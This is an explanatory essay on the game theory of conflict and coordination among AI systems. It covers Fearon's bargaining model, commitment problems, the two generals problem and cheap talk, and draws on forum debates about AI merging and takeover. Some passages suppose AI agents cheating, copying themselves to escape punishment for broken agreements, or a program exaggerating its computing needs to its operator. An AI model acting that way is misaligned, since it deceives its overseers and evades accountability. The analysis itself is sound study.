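# Would machines fight less than humans? Reliable communication, verifiable commitments and the game theory of AI coordination

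## Why might machines fight less than humans?

Conflict among artificial intelligence (AI) systems is a subject in both AI safety and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Software agents that bargain, trade or defend property for different owners will sometimes have incompatible goals. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to settle such disputes with far less loss than people do, because software might be able to prove that the information it shares is true, make binding promises and let others inspect how it works. Others doubt that machines would have any such advantage.

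In this literature, fighting includes any costly conflict, violent or not. A costly conflict is an outcome that every party likes less than some other outcome they could have reached together. A war fits the definition if both states would have preferred the final border without the deaths. So does a strike that ends with a wage the firm and the union would both have accepted on the first day. Whether a conflict is costly in this sense depends on who counts as a party. Two governments may both gain power and prestige from a war whose destruction falls on ordinary people, and if they are the only parties counted, the war may not be a costly conflict.

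The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared AI systems with corporations in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list. Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade, but then they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things that the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but find it harder to keep everyone in the larger firm working for its owners. Dai suggested that two AI systems face the same choice but might find merging much more attractive, since they could hand their resources to one successor that pursues a combination of their goals. Difficulties with bargaining, enforcement and private information arise whether or not anyone merges, and each is a separate reason why parties who could all gain end up losing.

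Dai returned to the subject in a 2019 forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He thought AI systems would probably coordinate more easily than humans can, and on a larger scale. The comments on the post include many of the arguments for and against this view.

### The argument in outline

The case for peaceful machines has four steps:

1. Fighting wastes resources, so the parties to a fight could usually have found a settlement that all of them liked better.
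2. They miss that settlement because they are ignorant of one another's strength and intentions, or because they do not trust one another to keep a bargain.
3. AI systems could remove both the ignorance and the distrust.
4. AI systems would therefore fight less than humans do.

Few people dispute that fighting is wasteful, but how wasteful is open to question. In a later forum exchange about AI takeover, one commenter pointed out that an AI system able to build power plants around a star might consider the damage from a war on Earth negligible, even if rebuilding took fifty years. Both sides would still do better by settling than by fighting. But the damage avoided would be tiny compared with what the winner stood to gain, so a small mistake about who would win could outweigh the benefit of settling.

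The argument depends most on the third step, which is ambiguous. People who say that AI systems could communicate reliably may mean any of three things.

### What reliable communication can mean

Suppose one state sends another this message: we have ten thousand soldiers at the border, and we will not cross it.

A message can be reliable in the sense that it arrives complete and on time, and the receiver understands it as the sender meant it. Computers are good at the delivery, at least. But a state can still lie about the size of its army, or promise peace while planning to invade. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it requires no sacrifice, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked.

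A message may also be reliable because the receiver can check it. If the sender lets inspectors count the soldiers, it has made a verifiable disclosure, which means revealing information in a form the other party can test. Inspection is less useful for checking the promise, because the soldiers already exist but next month's decision has not been made yet. AI agents might differ from people here if one could inspect the program that will make the other's decision.

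In the strictest sense, a reliable message binds its sender. If the state's promise not to cross the border is binding in this way, it is a credible commitment, which is a limit on the state's own future actions that others have good reason to believe will hold.

An example from the 2019 discussion shows that a peaceful deal can fail without a way to enforce it, even when neither side is hiding anything. Everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, give A the victory on nine of the ten faces, and save $2 trillion between them. But if B wins the roll, A can still attack, with the same 0.9 chance of winning. If it does, B's overall chance of being conquered is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99, compared with 0.9 in an ordinary war. Paying B to give up peacefully has the same problem,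 because A can take the payment back once it rules B.

### Why two players who want cooperation still defect

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the same difficulty with four numbers. Its two players, meaning parties who each choose an action, are here two states that have agreed to disarm. A state cooperates by disarming and defects by keeping its weapons. Each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are payoffs, which measure how much a player values an outcome. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

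| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a dominant action for Row, meaning that it gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does. The same is true for Column, so both defect and each gets 1. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. A state that disarmed alone would get 0 instead of 1.

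Both states would still be better off if they both switched to cooperation, where each gets 3. A change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off is a Pareto improvement. Mutual defection is a simple example of wasteful conflict because it leaves a Pareto improvement unused.

This can happen even if neither state is hostile or confused. Each prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection and could truthfully tell the other so. But mutual cooperation depends on both states' choices, and each state controls only its own. Perfect communication doesn't change the payoffs in the table. Neither does proof of what each side owns or wants today, since both states already know the payoffs and have yet to choose.

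An enforceable contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both states accept a fine of *f* points for defecting. Defecting against a cooperator now scores 5 − *f*, which is less than the 3 points from cooperating if *f* is greater than 2. Defecting against a defector scores 1 − *f*, which is less than the 0 points from cooperating if *f* is greater than 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation the dominant action, so neither state defects and neither is fined. This works only if a court can collect the fine from an unwilling state.

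Even with a court that enforces contracts perfectly, players can still disagree about which contract to sign. This table leaves out that problem because only one of its outcomes is better for both players than mutual defection. If the players could instead divide the 6 points of mutual cooperation however they liked, splits of 4 and 2, 3 and 3, and 2 and 4 would all be better for both of them than the 1 point each gets from mutual defection. No move from one of these splits to another is a Pareto improvement, because whatever one player gains the other loses.

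Participants in the 2019 discussion disagreed about how much this matters. One commenter thought bargaining was a big obstacle to human cooperation, citing two children fighting over a toy, a couple arguing about the dishes, and war. Dai thought enforcement was usually the larger problem. He said big companies lose a great deal to shirking, infighting and empire-building because nobody can enforce a deal in which everyone stops. He added that academics chase publications because a promise to reward publications is easier to enforce than a promise to reward work on the most important problems.

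These are good examples of failed enforcement, but they come from inside institutions, where salaries and ranks have already settled much of who gets what, and rival states have no such starting point. Dai tentatively suggested that AI systems with access to their own utility functions (numerical scales of how much they value each outcome) could bargain by feeding them into formal rules for dividing gains. They would still have to agree on the rule and believe each other's numbers.

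### The argument from the space of possible minds

Dai's 2019 post relied mainly on merging. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a approach in which he hoped humans could live safely under the laws that robots use among themselves. Dai objected that agents that merged would not need those laws. In the comments, Hanson called the claim that AI is vastly better at coordination implausible on its face, but said he was open to argument. Dai then made a more general argument.

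Dai argued that people who design AI systems, or some evolutionary process among the systems themselves, will sooner or later explore a much larger range of possible minds than biological evolution could. Some of those minds, he reasoned, must be much better at coordinating than humans. Since coordination brings a large competitive advantage, he expected designers to aim for it or competition to select for it. He allowed that the winning designs might give up some ability to coordinate in exchange for something else of value, but he saw no specific reason to expect this by default.

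Other commenters suggested that such minds could reveal their code and an exact record of their past, while people can offer only their own accounts and fallible memories. Humans also care a good deal about their own survival, status and pleasures, which limits how far they will go for a group, but an AI system that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to care which machine made them.

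That last difference would remove the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players care only about their combined payoff, each values mutual cooperation at 6, a single defection at 5 and mutual defection at 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

Hanson's main objection applies even to this favourable case. He had written that many other factors influence coordination, and that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, but they can still swerve to the same side. Colleagues who share a goal and trust one another's honesty still misjudge how burdensome a request will be for the person who has to carry it out. Dai found Hanson's remark puzzling, because he thought most coordination costs in the real world came from differences in values. Both may be right, since differences in values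 could account for most of these costs today, and removing those differences could still leave enough confusion for serious failures. Hanson stayed sceptical. In a later essay, quoted in the forum post *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, he found it quite implausible that all advanced AI systems would naturally merge into one.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, questioned whether competition leads to cooperation. He pointed out that in biological evolution, groups that cooperate have advantages, but a gene does even better if its carrier takes the benefits without contributing, so selection can favour free riders. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to ensure that it is mutual. This answers the objection, but I think it also narrows the argument. Competition rewards coordination only where agents can identify and exclude free riders, so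 the argument again depends on whether AI systems could have a mechanism for doing that.

Coordination might, however, be harder for software than for people. One commenter observed that human bodies make it easier to punish someone who breaks an agreement, since a person can be in only one place and finds it difficult to hide from a government. A program that can copy itself to any computer might break an agreement and disappear. The fine *f* in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however large, has no effect on a player the court cannot find. This problem is most serious when agreements rely on punishment afterwards. It matters less if the parties can make cheating impossible in advance, for example by placing the disputed resources under joint control before either side has to trust the other.

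The same commenter thought that AI systems might vary much more than humans in their goals and ways of thinking, and so be less predictable to one another. This is a problem for Dai, because his argument depends on that variety. If the range of possible minds is wide enough to include excellent coordinators, it also includes pairs of minds with almost nothing in common. Copies of a single model might avoid the problem because they could have nearly identical values, and no human can produce a million people that similar. Barnett doubted that this would unite AI systems in general. He argued that separate training runs and later adjustments would make them differ, and that even exact copies might each put their own interests first.

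Greater intelligence would not obviously make machines fight less either, because an AI system that is better than humans at cooperating may also be better at cheating. Dai replied that AI systems would also become better at detecting cheats, so he saw no reason to think they would cheat one another more successfully than humans cheat each other. But if deception and detection improve at the same rate, machines might trust one another no more than people do. Dai's position requires detection to improve faster, and another commenter thought it unclear that it would.

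*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a forum question from 2023, raises a related objection to the mechanisms that people usually propose. It says AI systems seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions that they could combine. It also compares AI systems reading one another's code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Researchers would need far better methods for interpreting the internals of AI systems before AI systems could coordinate this way.

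### Would the ability to coordinate grow gradually?

Barnett accepted in 2019 that cooperation would probably become easier. He expected this to continue existing trends, because most technologies had not disrupted long-run trends in conflict resolution and because AI systems would gradually learn the benefits of cooperation. In the later exchange about AI takeover, he argued that the ability to coordinate is a continuous variable, and that humans will probably hand over control of the world when AI systems are only modestly better at coordinating than people. He concluded that people would then be able to see any concentration of power early and pull back.

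Dai objected that developers already merge AI models by combining their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Barnett replied that by merging he meant two agents becoming one agent that pursues the values of both. Dai then asked why current systems' inability to do this should be meaningful evidence about future ones. Another commenter noted that an ability can grow continuously and still end with many systems acting as a single agent. Barnett was also confident that people would pull back in time, but one reply cited climate change and ransomware as obvious harms that nobody has managed to stop.

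Much of this disagreement is about timing. Barnett himself expected some AI systems to eventually coordinate with one another much better than humans do, but he did not think greater intelligence would automatically cause this.

Even then, better coordination might not mean fewer fights. One commenter under Dai's 2019 post compared AI systems with a series of groups, from hunter-gatherers to farming societies to the European colonial powers, each of which could coordinate in ways that baffled its less organised opponents. Another commenter replied that these groups all still fought among themselves, perhaps because a larger and more complicated world gave them harder problems. The first commenter wondered whether the remaining fights had become milder. He suggested that a war between AI systems might consist of manoeuvres, propaganda and hacking, followed by a quick surrender in which the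 loser kept a smaller share of influence. He was much less confident of this than of the rest of his comparison. If he was right, machines might do far less damage than humans even if they fought as often.

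## Why do rational parties fight at all?

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that explaining a war requires identifying what stopped the governments from agreeing on a settlement beforehand. Even governments that think a war is worth the losses would prefer to get the same result without them. For this reason, he considered it incomplete to explain a war, as people often do, by saying that each side expected to gain more than it would lose.

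### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting reduces A's payoff by *cA* and B's by *cB*, whoever wins. On average, war therefore gives A *p* − *cA* and gives B 1 − *p* − *cB*.

A does better in peace if its share is above *p* − *cA*. B does better in peace if A's share is below *p* + *cB*, because B then keeps more than 1 − *p* − *cB*. Any division between these two limits is better for both states than war. These divisions form the bargaining range, which has width *cA* + *cB* and so exists whenever fighting costs anything. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them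 on average (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each person more than $30, such as $31 and $69, is therefore better for both than fighting.

Several familiar explanations of war do not solve this puzzle. A strong state can demand more than a weak one, but the bargaining range moves with *p*. If A would win with probability 0.9 and each side's cost is 0.1, the range runs from 0.8 to 1, so B gets a poor settlement but still does better than it would in a war. The lack of a world government explains why nothing prevents states from fighting, but not why they would choose to fight when war harms them both.

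Costs in the model are relative to the value of the prize, so the bargaining range is very narrow when the stakes are as high as in the earlier example of power plants around a star.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions, none of which he thought was strong. A must have a true probability of winning, even if neither state knows it. The states must be able to divide the prize finely. They must also not enjoy gambling, meaning that half the prize for certain is worth at least as much to them as an even chance of all of it. If these assumptions hold, a settlement always exists, so states that fight either failed to find it or could not trust each other to keep it.

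### When one side hides its costs

Suppose A and B agree that each has an even chance of winning, so *p* = 0.5. A's cost of fighting is 0.1. B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.30, and only B knows which. A thinks the two are equally likely. A makes one final demand, and B must accept it or fight. B accepts if the demand leaves it at least as well off as fighting would.

If B's cost is 0.05, B is determined. It expects 0.45 from a war and will let A have up to 0.55. If B's cost is 0.30, B is reluctant. It expects 0.20 from a war and will let A have up to 0.80. A therefore has two demands worth considering, 0.55 and 0.80.

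| A's demand | Determined B | Reluctant B | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Accepts, A gets 0.55 | Accepts, A gets 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | Fights, A gets 0.40 | Accepts, A gets 0.80 | 0.60 |

A does best by demanding 0.80, which leads to war half the time. A demand between 0.55 and 0.80 would get less from a reluctant B, and a determined B would still fight. A demand above 0.80 would always lead to war. If war occurs, the two sides together lose 0.15, and both would have been better off with any division giving A between 0.40 and 0.55.

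Both states in this example are rational and agree about who is stronger, but A finds the gamble worthwhile. It would play safe if its own cost of fighting were above 0.2, or if it thought the chance of facing a reluctant B was below 0.375. Fearon proved more generally that, for a broad class of beliefs about B's cost, A will run some risk of war as long as its own cost is small enough.

Whether war breaks out in the example depends on which kind of B is on the other side. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later article on Fearon's theory, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Explaining why a particular war occurred is then like explaining why a coin landed heads. The theory is better suited to predicting how often AI systems would fight than whether two particular systems will.

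A reluctant B gets 0.45 instead of 0.20 if A believes it is determined, so it has an incentive to lie. A therefore has no reason to believe a B that claims to be determined, and B can't prevent the war just by telling A what its cost is. Private information leads to war only when something like this incentive to lie keeps the parties from sharing it.

Secrets can also make states disagree about their chances of winning. If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values a fight at $80, so no split can satisfy both. Rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon attributed such disagreements to private information or to limits on how well people reason.

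Fearon used the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example of private information. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country even odds if it attacked at once. The Japanese had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved. Russia refused to make real concessions because it did not think Japan would dare to attack. Japan could not easily correct this mistake, because Russia would have dismissed general claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and a detailed account of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare. Fearon admitted that nobody had yet worked out the formal theory of this second difficulty.

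### When a promise does not bind

Secrets are a poor explanation for some long wars. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Fearon had observed that after a few years of fighting, each side usually understands the other's abilities and determination quite well.

Powell also questioned whether ignorance caused Britain's war with Germany in 1939. Britain was very uncertain about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, but as it learned more about them, it became less willing to satisfy him. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Better information would not have prevented a war of this kind, and might have started it sooner.

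Powell therefore studied disputes in which neither side has any secrets. Such disputes can still end in war if power is about to shift. Suppose A and B dispute a prize that is worth 1 this year and 1 again next year. A would win a war with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.1 next year. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. Both sides know all of this.

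If A attacks now, it expects to win 0.8 of two prizes, minus the 0.1 lost in fighting, or 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. If A waits, the most B can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year B could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so B won't settle for less and A can get at most 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, so A attacks.

War gives B 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the two sides together expect 1.8 out of a possible 2. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 1.6 and B 0.4. A could take all of this year's prize and 0.6 of next year's. But next year B could get 0.8 by fighting, rather than the 0.4 it would have under the deal, so it would demand new terms. A expects this and rejects the deal. If B could bind itself today, A would accept, and B would end up with 0.4 instead of 0.3.

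Powell found that this kind of war is unavoidable if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than war would waste in total. In the example, B's expected gain from fighting rises by 0.5, from 0.3 to 0.8, and war wastes only 0.2. If the shift were smaller, and A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, peace could give A as much as 1.5, and A would have nothing to gain by attacking.

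Fearon argued that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack later. He thought this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, because Russia's army was growing. Russia might have wished to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon did not think this was enough to cause the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

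A rising state can sometimes reassure its rival by giving up some of its new strength, as European powers did when they let others make compensating gains. AI systems might need such arrangements more often than states do, because a new model or data centre could change a system's abilities much faster than economic growth changes a country's strength.

Power can also shift because one side passes up the chance to strike first. Suppose each side wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks first, and each loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. Each then needs at least 0.55 of the prize to hold back. Together they need 1.1, so no division of the prize satisfies both. Software that could disable a rival's computers before the rival responded would create this kind of advantage. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages among states were often large enough to cause war by themselves.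 He thought they were more likely to narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems worse.

A similar problem arises when the prize is a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Computing power could be a prize of this kind for AI systems, since a system that gained some would be stronger in the next dispute.

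Powell described another commitment problem, which does not require a shift in power. Staying armed is expensive, and a state may prefer one war now to paying for defence indefinitely. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. A binding agreement to disarm would have let both countries avoid war and stop paying for weapons.

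### Prizes that cannot be split

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise, because only one side can have what both want. Fearon accepted that this could cause a rational war, but he thought it was rarely the real reason. States can pay compensation or trade one issue for another, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was about which prince should take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in theory have taken turns, but custom and domestic politics ruled this out.

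Parties can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done for construction contracts. Powell used this idea to argue that indivisible prizes are another commitment problem. War is also a lottery, but one that destroys value. If each side has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1 and loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.4 to each and a coin toss is worth 0.5. A peaceful lottery with the same odds as a war always gives both sides more.

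This works even for parties that enjoy gambling, which Fearon's result did not cover. Suppose each side values a share *x* of the prize at *x*², so half of it is worth only 0.25. The whole prize is still worth 1, so war is still worth 0.4 to each side. Each would demand a share of about 0.63 to stay at peace, because 0.63² is about 0.4, and they cannot both have that much. But a coin toss for the whole prize is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer it to war.

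But the lottery only works if the loser accepts the result. In Dai's example of the ten-sided die, A attacks anyway if it loses the roll, which raises B's chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99. That figure assumes that B surrenders if it loses the roll, and B might not. One chance in ten of winning a war is better than surrender if B's losses from fighting would be worth less than a tenth of the prize. In that case whichever side loses the roll will fight, so the lottery doesn't prevent war.

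### Leaders and their mistakes

The model treats each state as a single rational actor, but real governments contain people with different interests. Fearon set aside wars in which leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thought such wars were very important in practice.

Powell showed how a struggle for power inside a state can lead to war abroad. Suppose two states have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each state as a whole expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both gain from any division that gives each more than 0.4. But a faction rules one of the states and controls everything the state owns while it holds office. The faction has a 0.5 chance of keeping office in peace and a 0.9 chance after a victory, and it loses everything in a defeat. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the faction. Peace is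 worth half of the state's share, so the faction needs a share of at least 0.72. The other state expects 0.4 from war and will not give up more than 0.6, so the two states fight.

The faction might choose peace if its domestic opponents could promise it enough of the state's resources after it lost office. But they would have no reason to keep that promise once they were in power. An AI agent negotiating for such a faction would face the same calculation, however good it was at bargaining.

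Leaders also make mistakes. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that both sides often expect to win because of moods with no basis in fact. Fearon reasoned that if secrets were the main cause of disagreements about strength, leaders who met a tough bargaining stand should sometimes have concluded that the other side was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this, so he suggested that such disagreements might owe more to the limits of human reasoning than to secrets.

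This favours machines, because AI systems that drew better conclusions from the same evidence could avoid some of the wars that humans fight, without any new way of proving facts or binding themselves. It is hard to say how many, since Fearon reported that he had found no examples and had not made a systematic count.

### A wider list of causes

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) extends Fearon's list of causes of conflict to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. The paper, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, adds miscoordination and conflict-prone preferences to Fearon's private information and commitment problems.

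Miscoordination occurs when a peaceful equilibrium exists but the parties fail to reach it because neither knows what the other will do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If each is confident enough that the other will swerve, both keep going and they crash. Something similar happens in bargaining when both sides firmly commit to incompatible demands.

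Some preferences make parties more prone to conflict. These include a taste for risk, an unwillingness ever to stop punishing an opponent, and spite, which means valuing another party's loss. Mild versions narrow the bargaining range, which is the set of outcomes that everyone prefers to fighting. In extreme cases that set may be empty, and the fight is then not a costly conflict by the usual definition.

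Clifton and colleagues argued informally that, apart from a few implausible cases, their full list of causes covers every way costly conflict can arise between agents that maximise their expected payoff. Better communication could help with some of these causes much more than with others.

| Cause of conflict | Could proof of facts help? | Could binding promises help? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Yes, if each side can prove what it knows and chooses to | Yes, if the other side promises not to exploit what it learns |
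| Shifting power or first-strike advantages | No, since both sides may already know the facts | Yes |
| A prize that cannot be split | No | Yes, if the loser of a lottery has to accept the result |
| Miscoordination | Sometimes, if it shows each side what the other will do | Sometimes, but incompatible promises can cause a fight |
| Conflict-prone preferences | Not with the preferences themselves | Only if some deal is still better for everyone |

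In the simplest kind of miscoordination, two states each want to attack only when they expect the other to. Fearon thought they should be able to sort this out through ordinary conversation. Incompatible commitments are harder to prevent. Clifton and colleagues pointed out that even agents that can perfectly prove facts and bind themselves may sometimes have to commit before they know what the others have committed to.

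## What does talk achieve when nothing binds the speakers?

In the simplest kind of miscoordination, each side would attack only if it expected the other to. Messages that arrive and make sense should be enough to prevent an attack, but even that is harder to achieve than it sounds.

### Two generals and a messenger

Computer scientists illustrate the difficulty with a story about two generals, which *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses in detail. The generals' armies hold two hills, with an enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at the same time they will win, but an army that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy might capture.

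General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A will not attack yet. General B realises this and sends the messenger back with a confirmation. That arrives too, but B doesn't know whether A received it, and A will not attack without it. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A wouldn't know whether that message had arrived.

No number of confirmations is enough to guarantee that both generals attack together. Suppose the smallest number of delivered messages that made a plan work was five. Whoever sent the fifth message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if the fifth message never arrives. Four messages were therefore enough. The same reasoning applies to the fourth message, then the third, and so on, until the generals attack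 together without having exchanged any messages. That is impossible, because they had no plan to begin with.

The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one level to this series. Halpern and Moses proved that generals who are certain to attack together must have common knowledge that they are attacking. Morris and Shin (1996) state the general result that perfect coordination requires common knowledge, and this applies to computer processors as well as people.

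The higher levels can matter even when everybody already knows the fact. Suppose two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's mud but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He asks whether either of them knows that their own forehead is muddy, and both say no. Each child then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes. When the father asks again, both say yes. Without the announcement they could not have worked this out, because neither knew that the other had seen any mud. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

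### Why confirmations can make things worse

The generals in the story insist on certainty. Halpern and Moses pointed out that if the generals know how often messages go missing, they can make it very likely that both will attack, for example by having A send twenty messengers. But the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that a small chance of losing a message can prevent joint action even between players willing to accept some risk.

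In a simplified version of his game, the enemy is strong with probability 0.6 and weak with probability 0.4, and only General A knows which. A general who attacks a strong enemy loses 2. If the enemy is weak, each general gains 1 when both attack, but a general who attacks alone loses 2. A general who waits gets 0. If the enemy is weak, A's computer automatically emails B's, and the two computers then confirm each message they receive until one fails to arrive. Each message has a 1% chance of failing. Each general sees only how many messages his own computer has sent.

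1. If the enemy is strong, A's computer sends nothing and A waits.
2. If B has heard nothing, either the enemy is strong (probability 0.6) or it is weak and the first message failed (0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004). The enemy is almost certainly strong, so B waits.
3. If A's computer has sent exactly one message, either that message failed (0.01) or B's confirmation did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case B has heard nothing and is waiting. A would be risking a loss of 2 for a gain of 1 at slightly worse than even odds, so A waits.
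4. If B's computer has sent exactly one confirmation, it is slightly more likely that this confirmation failed than that A's reply to it did. If it failed, A has sent only one message and is waiting, as in step 3. So B waits too.

The same argument applies to A after two messages, B after two, and so on forever. After a hundred confirmations, both generals know that the enemy is weak, and each knows that the other knows, yet neither attacks. A more reliable network wouldn't change this, because even if only one message in a million failed, the two explanations for the silence would still be almost equally likely. But if a general who attacked a weak enemy alone lost 0.5 instead of 2, an almost even chance of joint victory would be worth the risk.

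Removing the confirmations would also help. Suppose A can email B only once and B cannot reply. If B attacks whenever the email arrives, attacking is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 to A. B has good reason to attack when it arrives, so the generals can coordinate 99 times out of 100. When confirmations are possible, a missing one is evidence that the previous message was lost. Agreeing to ignore confirmations would not solve this, because A would still have good reason to wait if none arrived.

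Later work shows that coordination depends heavily on how information spreads. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate as long as few enough messages fail. *Faulty Communication* found that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds under more realistic timing and for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

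The result also depends on how many steps ahead the generals reason. Two people who stopped after a few steps might well attack after ten confirmations, and they would win. AI systems that reasoned through more steps than people do could therefore coordinate worse in this game.

### What a perfect channel changes

If every message arrived after exactly one second, and both generals knew this, one message would be enough, because a second after A sent the order, it would be common knowledge that B had it.

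Halpern and Moses proved that guaranteeing a message's arrival doesn't help the generals if it could take any length of time. Even a small uncertainty about the delivery time is a problem. Suppose each message arrives either instantly or one second later. A has to wait one second to be sure that B has the message. B may have received it instantly, so B has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that A is sure. But B may have received it a second late, so A has to wait two seconds to be sure that B knows this. Each further level of knowledge takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the generals never reach it.

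A shared clock solves this. If A writes the time on the message, and both generals know that delivery takes at most a second, the message becomes common knowledge one second after the time written on it.

No real clocks agree perfectly, and Halpern and Moses concluded that, strictly speaking, neither people nor practical computer networks can gain common knowledge of anything new. But only actions that must happen at exactly the same instant need strict common knowledge. Armies that can attack a few seconds apart need something weaker, which a network with a known maximum delay can provide. AI systems could coordinate well in such cases, since programs can use accurate clocks or read from the same memory. People with a telephone seldom have much trouble either, so the AI systems' advantage is probably small.

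### When the listener has reason to doubt

A message can be transmitted without error and still be a lie. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much one party will reveal to another whose decision affects them both.

Suppose a program needs between 0 and 100 units of computing power, with every amount equally likely, and only the program knows how much. The operator wants to provide exactly that amount, but the program prefers 5 units more. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the gap between the amount provided and the amount it prefers. If the operator believed exact requests, the program would always add 5. If the operator subtracted 5 to correct for this, the program would add 10, so the operator can't believe any exact request.

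A vague request can be credible. Suppose the program can only report that its need is low (below 13.3), medium (13.3 to 46.7) or high (above 46.7), and the operator grants the middle of the reported range, which is 6.7, 30 or 73.3 units. A program that needs 40 units would like to have 45. Since 30 is closer to 45 than 73.3 is, it does better by truthfully reporting a medium need than by exaggerating.

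The wider the gap between their interests, the vaguer the requests have to be. A program that wanted 1 extra unit could choose among as many as seven believable requests. One that wanted 10 extra could choose between two. If it wanted 25 or more, nothing it said would be informative.

The theory also allows the operator to ignore every request, and then the program may as well send nonsense. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) considered this absurd when the parties share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argued that people start with the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

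Talk often achieves little in crisis bargaining, because a reluctant state gains by seeming determined. Farrell and Rabin illustrate the same problem with a job applicant who wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability, so her employer learns nothing when she says she is able. Talk can convey more in negotiations where the parties' interests overlap, and Farrell and Rabin cite theoretical work in which talk affects how people bargain.

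### Promises about what one will do

Farrell and Rabin used two tests to decide whether to believe a statement of intent. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Talk completely solves the problem of two friends who want to eat together and don't care where, because what they say passes both tests. If one says she is going to a certain restaurant, she wants her friend to believe her only if she is really going, and once he believes her, she wants to go.

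Coordinating is harder when two people want to meet but prefer different places. Each may announce their own favourite, which leaves them no closer to agreeing on one. In an experiment that Farrell and Rabin describe, players of a similar game coordinated much better when only one of them could speak. Two sides choosing among peaceful settlements face a similar problem, since both want a deal but each prefers a different one. Talking can help them find one, though they may waste much of the gain arguing over it.

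In the stag hunt, a more awkward case, two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Both hunting stag and both hunting rabbits are equilibria, but stag is the better choice only for a hunter who thinks the probability that the other will also hunt stag is above 7/8.

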